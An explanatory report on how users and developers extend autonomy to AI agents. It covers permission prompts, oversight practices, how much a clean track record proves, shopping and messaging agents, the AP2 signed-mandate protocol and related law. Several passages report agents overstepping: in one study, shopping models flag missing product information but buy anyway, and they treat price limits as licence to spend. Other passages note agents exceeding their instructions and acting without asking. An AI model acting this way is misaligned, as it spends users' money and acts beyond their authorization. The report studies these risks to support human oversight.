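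The agent wrote practically all the committed code in under 20 percent of sessions in February and in over 50 percent by late summer. Individual developers may not have changed this much, since those who joined later may have differed from the early ones. But people clearly handed over the work before agents matched their own standard of security, because the agent's code in these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

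Anthropic's August change of default makes the February measures harder to repeat. New users on the affected plans now start with automated review, so a session without permission prompts no longer means that the user chose to go without them. Anthropic's June figures predate the change, but the share of interactive sessions that started with permission checks turned off, a quarter, can't be added to the February curve because it doesn't measure full auto-approval. Users who had already set another default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so their later choices would be better evidence of the effect of experience.

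### Differences between developers and between tasks

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, who rated how independently their agents worked on 11 kinds of activity on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers gave a 4 or 5 more often for testing (53 percent) than for planning (34 percent). Yet differences between activities accounted for only 2.1 percent of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent.

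Much of the other 70.3 percent could come from people varying an agent's freedom from task to task in their own ways. Developers may also have read the scale differently, so that one person's 3 meant the same as another's 4, which would exaggerate how much they differed.

Another survey seems at first to show that the task matters more. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI, and sorted 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In the median answer, the developer would let AI produce the work but had to approve it before it took effect. In 26 percent of answers, developers accepted more autonomy than that, including 16 percent in which they accepted full automation.

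Compared with programming, the odds of accepting more autonomy were about a third as high for work such as mentoring and communication, and about 1.7 times as high for testing, code review and security. But the factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the kind of work, together explained only 7 percent of the variation in their model. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49 percent. In both surveys, an agent's freedom therefore seems to depend more on who is using it than on the task.

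Developers with more experience with AI and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of programming experience made no clear difference. Developers were less likely to let AI produce the work when they felt more accountable for a task, and more likely to let it decide without their approval when they found the task more demanding. Finding a task demanding is a poor reason to give an agent more authority, because it doesn't make the agent any safer.

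Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions. These developers used no more safeguards, and they tended to look less closely when an agent asked for approval. Among careful code reviewers, 61 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

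Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

Neither sample represents developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited current users through LinkedIn, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and suspicious ones. Almost two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed one company, where 14.9 percent of those invited responded. They recorded what people would accept rather than what they did. The answers are probably more than a year old, because they appear to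 come from the same survey that *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes. That survey covered 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025, and Choudhuri and colleagues also had 860 responses before they dropped 412 for saying too little.

### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In 66 percent of the 175 answers, developers mentioned reliability. In 59 percent, they mentioned at least one property that matters even if the agent isn't reliable. Some wanted to see what the agent was doing and why (35 percent of all answers), limit what it could reach (34 percent), or be able to undo its mistakes (19 percent). One hoped to make it difficult for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

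Limiting what an agent can do, making its actions visible and making them reversible all reduce the expected loss from a mistake. Users can set up some of these safeguards without waiting for a better model.

Permission prompts are only one way to notice mistakes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight.

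| Form of oversight | What developers did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Some left the defaults alone, and several felt they had little control |
| Planning together | Agreed on a plan and divided the task into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs and stopped the agent if it seemed stuck | Most rarely did it, and a redirected agent often failed to recover |
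| Review afterwards | Read the code changes and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and each fix meant another full review |

Monitoring was rare among the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. This fits poorly with Anthropic's account of watchful experienced users, and with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The interviewees mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The four forms partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a task.

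Some interviewees trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One said of an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." An expert who delegates because they can check the work has the opposite reason, but both users would look the same in a log of auto-approved sessions. Before turning off an approval prompt, a person should therefore ask what other oversight would catch a mistake and whether they know enough to use it.

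### What a clean record shows

A run of successes is the usual argument for giving an agent more freedom. Suppose an agent has done something 100 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A record of 100 actions without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The agent's actual rate may well be much lower, but 100 actions are too few to show it. For longer runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of actions.

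The last column shows the longest repair time at which the record justifies dropping the prompt. It combines the limit with the earlier rule that a prompt is worth showing when p × d × L > c, and assumes a person who notices every bad request (d = 1) and takes 5 seconds to answer (c = 5).

| Actions without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Drop the prompt if a mistake takes less than |
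|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 36 seconds to repair |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 83 minutes |

A record of 100 actions without a mistake is enough to trust an agent with filing mail, but not with anything that would take an afternoon to fix. It is almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An agent with a 1 in 5,000 chance of wiping a mailbox at each action has a 98 percent chance of completing its first 100 actions without doing so, but a 63 percent chance of wiping the mailbox at least once over 5,000 actions.

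Real records are usually weaker evidence than the formula assumes. If the person would notice only half of the failures, 100 apparently clean actions are consistent with a failure rate of about 6 percent. A hundred similar actions in one session may all succeed or fail together, so they count as closer to one trial than a hundred. The record also applies only to similar conditions, as Summer Yue found when she moved from a test inbox to her real one.

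### Extending authority one kind of action at a time

Suppose the traveller is back from Lisbon and wants an agent to take over part of the mailbox. The evidence supports a procedure like this:

1. Choose one narrow kind of action, such as archiving newsletters. A good record at archiving does not qualify the agent to delete anything.
2. Limit the possible damage before relying on the record, for example with a mail connection that can archive but not delete.
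3. Approve each action at first and keep a record. Note whether the action was right and whether the traveller had authorized it. Count every refusal and correction as a failure.
4. Decide beforehand how many clean actions are enough, based on how long a mistake would take to repair. If returning a message to the inbox takes a minute, 100 is ample.
5. Drop the prompt for that action only, and check a sample afterwards. If the traveller checks one in five, the next 100 actions add only 20 to the record.
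6. Write down when the permission ends. One overreach should bring the prompts back immediately, and an ordinary mistake should restart the count. A new model, a new tool or a much larger task also calls for a new trial.

People seem willing to grant narrow permissions if a product offers them. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared a system that lets users choose a permission's scope with a baseline. Participants granted scoped permissions 46.3 percent of the time with the new system and 13.3 percent with the baseline. Permissions they had already granted then covered 41.9 percent of the agent's tool calls, so even narrow permissions saved many prompts. The sample was very small, and the study did not measure whether participants chose wisely.

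Only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted a lasting record of what an agent had accessed. This record, like the facts in a permission prompt, should come from software rather than from the agent's own account.

A rule that returns an agent to prompts after its first failure will sometimes restrict a good agent. Over 100 actions, an agent that fails 0.1 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once, while one that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance. The rule therefore catches most bad agents, and the owner of a good one occasionally has to run an extra trial. Setting the rule in advance also guards against the overreaction to visible mistakes that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. The traveller would go back to approving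 newsletters for a while but could still let the agent do the other things it does well.

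## Letting agents buy, book and write to people

Most of the evidence on how people give agents more freedom comes from programmers, whose agents mainly change files. When the general public uses agents, the riskiest actions are usually spending money and contacting other people.

### What people say they would allow

In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable letting a shopping agent spend without their final approval. Fifty-six percent would not let AI shop for them at all, and another 24 percent would insist on approving every transaction. Only 10 percent would allow purchases above $25 without approval.

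In a survey of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, 74 percent would let an agent do tasks such as negotiating deals or reordering products, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. Chain Store Age reports that only 32 percent would let the agent make the final choice within set limits and then make the payment themselves, and only 9 percent would let it complete the purchase. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* also finds that most people are uncomfortable letting an agent pay, even among those who would let it fill the basket.

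A survey by Croud, a marketing agency, got a very different result: 69 percent of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026). The gap is hard to explain, since someone who would let an agent reorder toilet paper should count as willing in both this poll and YouGov's. People may find it easier to agree to "something" than to name a sum of money. The YouGov and Accenture figures are probably more accurate, since the two separate surveys roughly agree.

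People may be more relaxed about messages. In a June YouGov poll of 1,126 American adults, 28 percent said they would definitely or probably let AI answer their calls and messages without human oversight. The same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. On that question, the figure was 52 percent among people who use AI daily and 8 percent among those who never use it.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 25.3 percent of answers about communication, 21.1 percent about travel and 17.0 percent about personal finance. The sample was unusually comfortable with AI, and 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. When those who wanted some automation explained in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8 percent of answers explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final decision. Many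 people seem to choose approval when a pollster offers it but don't think to ask for it themselves.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can operate websites for the user. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified every request that a random sample of 100,000 users made to this agent between July and October 2025. Each percentage below is a share of the requests in its row, and one request can include several tasks.

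| Kind of request | Preparing | Committing |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Search: 71.9%; add to basket: 19.8% | Buy: 5% or less |
| Services | Search: 54.5% | Buy: 20.2% |
| Flights and other transport | Search: 93.4% | Book: 9.5% |
| Lodging | Search: 92.9% | Book: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | Search: 73.8% | Book: 25.0% |
| Email | Write or edit: 32.8% | Send: 9.6% |
| Social media and messaging | Write: 34.0% | Send a message: 20.7% |
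| Professional networking | Search profiles: 53.8% | Send a message or connection request: 31.4% |

Restaurant requests include a booking far more often than lodging requests do. People's concern about cost and reversibility may explain the difference, because a table is usually free to reserve or cancel. A fifth of requests for services include a purchase, which fits this explanation less well.

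Surveys about agents focus on payments, but these users more often asked the agent to contact people. About 3.1 percent of all requests were to send an email, a message or a connection request, while at most 1.1 percent were to buy or book something.

The table can't show that people were afraid to let the agent pay, because shoppers without agents also search far more often than they buy. A person who makes 20 searches before one purchase may trust the agent completely. The 9.5 percent for flights in the logs is based on requests and Accenture's 9 percent is based on people polled, so the two figures agree only by coincidence. The users were also early adopters, and several of the researchers work for Perplexity.

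Later evidence suggests that buying through agents is still uncommon. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) notes that checkout inside AI platforms has had limited uptake so far.

### When an agent should buy without asking

Shimizu and colleagues also tested how much autonomy people would give an agent. Fifteen people took on the profiles of shoppers and judged a total of 270 possible purchases of clothing and hotel rooms. For each purchase, they chose whether the agent should buy automatically, ask for confirmation first or not buy. The researchers started with purchases that were favourable in every respect, then made one or two things worse, for instance by making the sale final.

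Even when every condition favoured the purchase, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements. They also disagreed a lot with each other. But a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79 percent, so the disagreement seems to come partly from stable differences between people. For the one person who judged every case, answers about clothing did not predict answers about hotels.

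The researchers then had 16 language models decide whether to make such purchases. The models almost always obeyed an explicit price limit, buying 0.4 percent of the time when an item cost 20 percent more than the limit. Below the limit, price had little effect. Unless the user's instructions were cautious, the models bought at least 91 percent of the time, whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the limit.

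Other warnings had less effect. The models bought 89 percent of items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. They did not buy 92 percent of final-sale clothing under the most cautious instruction, but that fell to 17 percent when they were told to "just buy the best match". In 60 percent of purchases where product information was missing or conflicting, the model had flagged the problem but bought anyway.

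A second model that checked the product information stopped every purchase that lacked good evidence. This check required 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. Giving each shopping model a list of a person's rules also helped, but the models still bought automatically in 11 to 48 percent of the cases where that person would not have allowed it. The rules came from the same cases used in the test, so the models would probably do worse on new purchases.

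The study had only 15 participants, who were playing a role, and two of them were researchers on the project. Still, the difference between price limits and other warnings suggests that agents treat a limit as permission to spend up to that amount. A traveller who expects to pay €210 but allows €250 should also tell the agent what counts as a good price.

### Whether buyers notice a poor choice

An agent can obey every limit and still choose badly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this in 1,000 trials per product category, placing the products in random positions and comparing what each model bought. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes from similar experiments that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". When agents negotiate with each other, people represented by weaker models can do systematically worse, according to research cited in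 *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*.

The buyer may not notice a poor choice by the agent. In the trip-planning task by He and colleagues, most people who checked each step still missed an itinerary that didn't match the request. A shopper who sees only the product the agent chose has even less information to judge it by. According to Gartner (2026), 54 percent of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy. If the agent buys automatically, though, a check after the purchase can only lead to a return.

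People also worry about whose interests the agent serves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants liked the idea of an agent to handle energy tariffs but had doubts about one provided by an energy supplier. All initially preferred an agent that gave advice but acted only with explicit permission.

### One purchase from instruction to refund

Suppose the traveller needs a cabin bag before the Lisbon trip.

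1. The instruction should include whatever would make the bag useless if it were wrong. "Buy me a cabin bag" leaves out the airline's size limit and the delivery date.
2. The price limit should include delivery. The traveller sets it at €90 and adds that about €70 is normal.
3. The choice of seller needs its own conditions. The agent finds a suitable bag for €72 from a shop that accepts returns, and the same bag for €45 from a new seller with no ratings and no returns. Both meet the price limit, so the traveller has to require a rated seller and a right of return.
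4. The confirmation before payment should show the size, seller, total price, delivery date and return terms, taken from the checkout page. It helps only if the traveller reads it, unlike the many people in Yan's study who approved unrequested travel insurance.
5. The refund requires a separate permission, because an agent that may buy has no automatic authority to return things. If the bag is too large, the agent can request a return and give the real reason, but the traveller should check that the money reaches the card before the return deadline passes.

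Agents differ in whether they ask for approval before acting. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and would require the user to watch while it did certain critical tasks, such as sending email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' safety features, contrasts ChatGPT's approval requests with Comet, which it found would proceed on its own once a user had started it. Comet users who wanted to confirm an action would therefore have had to say so in their instructions. Companies change these controls often, so it is worth testing a new agent on a cheap, returnable purchase.

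### How signed mandates record what the buyer authorized

An ordinary card payment doesn't show what the cardholder asked an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a record of that request. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). A FIDO Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the protocol further. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible system it built with Google for authorizing agents' purchases securely.

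The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both are tied to a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the merchant's offer. If anybody changes the price or the item afterwards, the code no longer matches.

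If the traveller is present, the shop signs an offer for the €72 bag. The traveller sees that exact offer on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model, and approves it. The mandates are then "closed", meaning they cover one specific purchase.

If the traveller will be away, they sign "open" mandates beforehand, which contain conditions, such as a maximum price, and a key that identifies the agent. The agent finds a bag and signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions before completing it. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to present another one unless the previous one was rejected. These rules are meant to prevent the agent from using a single approval to pay for several baskets.

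AP2 turns a buyer's limits into conditions that other companies' software can enforce, but the shopping agent drafts those conditions. If the agent leaves out the right of return, the €45 bag will pass every check, and the record will show that the traveller authorized it. The traveller can prevent this only by reading the conditions before signing. The protocol therefore still depends on users paying close attention, which they often fail to do with permission prompts.

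### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract made by a buyer's software can be binding even if no person reviewed it. A traveller whose agent buys the wrong bag will therefore usually have to pay for it. This is less certain if the agent exceeded its instructions, because the traveller can argue that the purchase was not theirs. But the seller normally can't see those instructions, and has a good argument that it relied on an ordinary order.

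Credit card protections may not help much when an agent makes a wrong purchase. US federal law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50, but use by someone the cardholder has allowed to use the card generally doesn't count as unauthorized. Lawmakers wrote that rule with people in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent that exceeds its authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge if goods never arrive or are not what the seller agreed to supply, but that doesn't cover an agent ordering the wrong item.

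A right to change one's mind is often more useful. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which would cover the bag. The right doesn't apply to flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the fare or booking terms matter much more for these.

Signed mandates could help either side in a dispute. If the bag cost more than the recorded limit, the traveller could show that the merchant and the payment companies should have refused the purchase. If the purchase met every recorded condition, the same record would help the merchant. AP2 specifies how to verify this evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes.

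Consumers expect the AI platform to be responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase, according to Forrester, though they aren't confident anyone will protect them. The experiments on blame were too inconsistent to suggest that others will agree. For now, buyers are safer assuming they will bear the loss and choosing refundable purchases.

### Whether a user can send an agent into a shop

A shop may not want agents on its site even if its customers do. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label its agent's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

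In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even to enter accounts whose owners had agreed. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges held that the user, with the agent's help, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. On September 10 the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

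The decision depended on how the agent worked. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the site, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The result might be different for an agent that logs in from a company's data centre, or for one that acts with more autonomy. The decision therefore covers a standing instruction to keep the household stocked less clearly than a request to buy one bag.

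Amazon also argued that the agent might not find customers the best price or product. The court considered this evidence of harm weak and abstract. The experiments with shopping agents suggest the concern is reasonable, but the risk is mainly to the customer, who can decide whether to take it.

The ruling is preliminary and covers only the two anti-hacking laws. Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of service. For a user, the practical risk is probably breaking the shop's rules, which could lead to losing their account, rather than facing a hacking charge. The ruling also doesn't decide who pays for a mistaken purchase, although it fits the general rule that an order placed by an agent counts as the user's own.

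### How recipients react

A person who gets a message from an agent never agreed to deal with one. The best evidence on recipients comes from research on AI writing tools, in which a person still sent or published the text. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a topic in a messaging app that could suggest replies. People rated their partners as more cooperative when the partners used more of the suggestions. But they rated a partner as less cooperative when they suspected that partner of using suggestions.

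Whether other people use AI also affects trust. Jakesch and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who thought people had written them. When participants thought the profiles were a mix, they placed less trust in hosts whose profiles they believed were written by AI. Someone whose colleagues all write their own messages may therefore lose more trust by using an agent than someone in an office where everybody uses one.

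These studies didn't test an agent that also decides to send the message. Such a message could bother recipients more, because the sender may never have read it. Senders have reservations too. The students in the OpenClaw study wanted to see the email to their professor before it went out, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which people felt less ownership of text that AI had written for them.

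An agent can reasonably be allowed to send messages that mainly give the recipient a fact they need. Marta mainly wants to know when the plane lands, and an agent can tell her that as well as the traveller can. An apology for missing the meeting is different, because she would want to know that the traveller wrote it.
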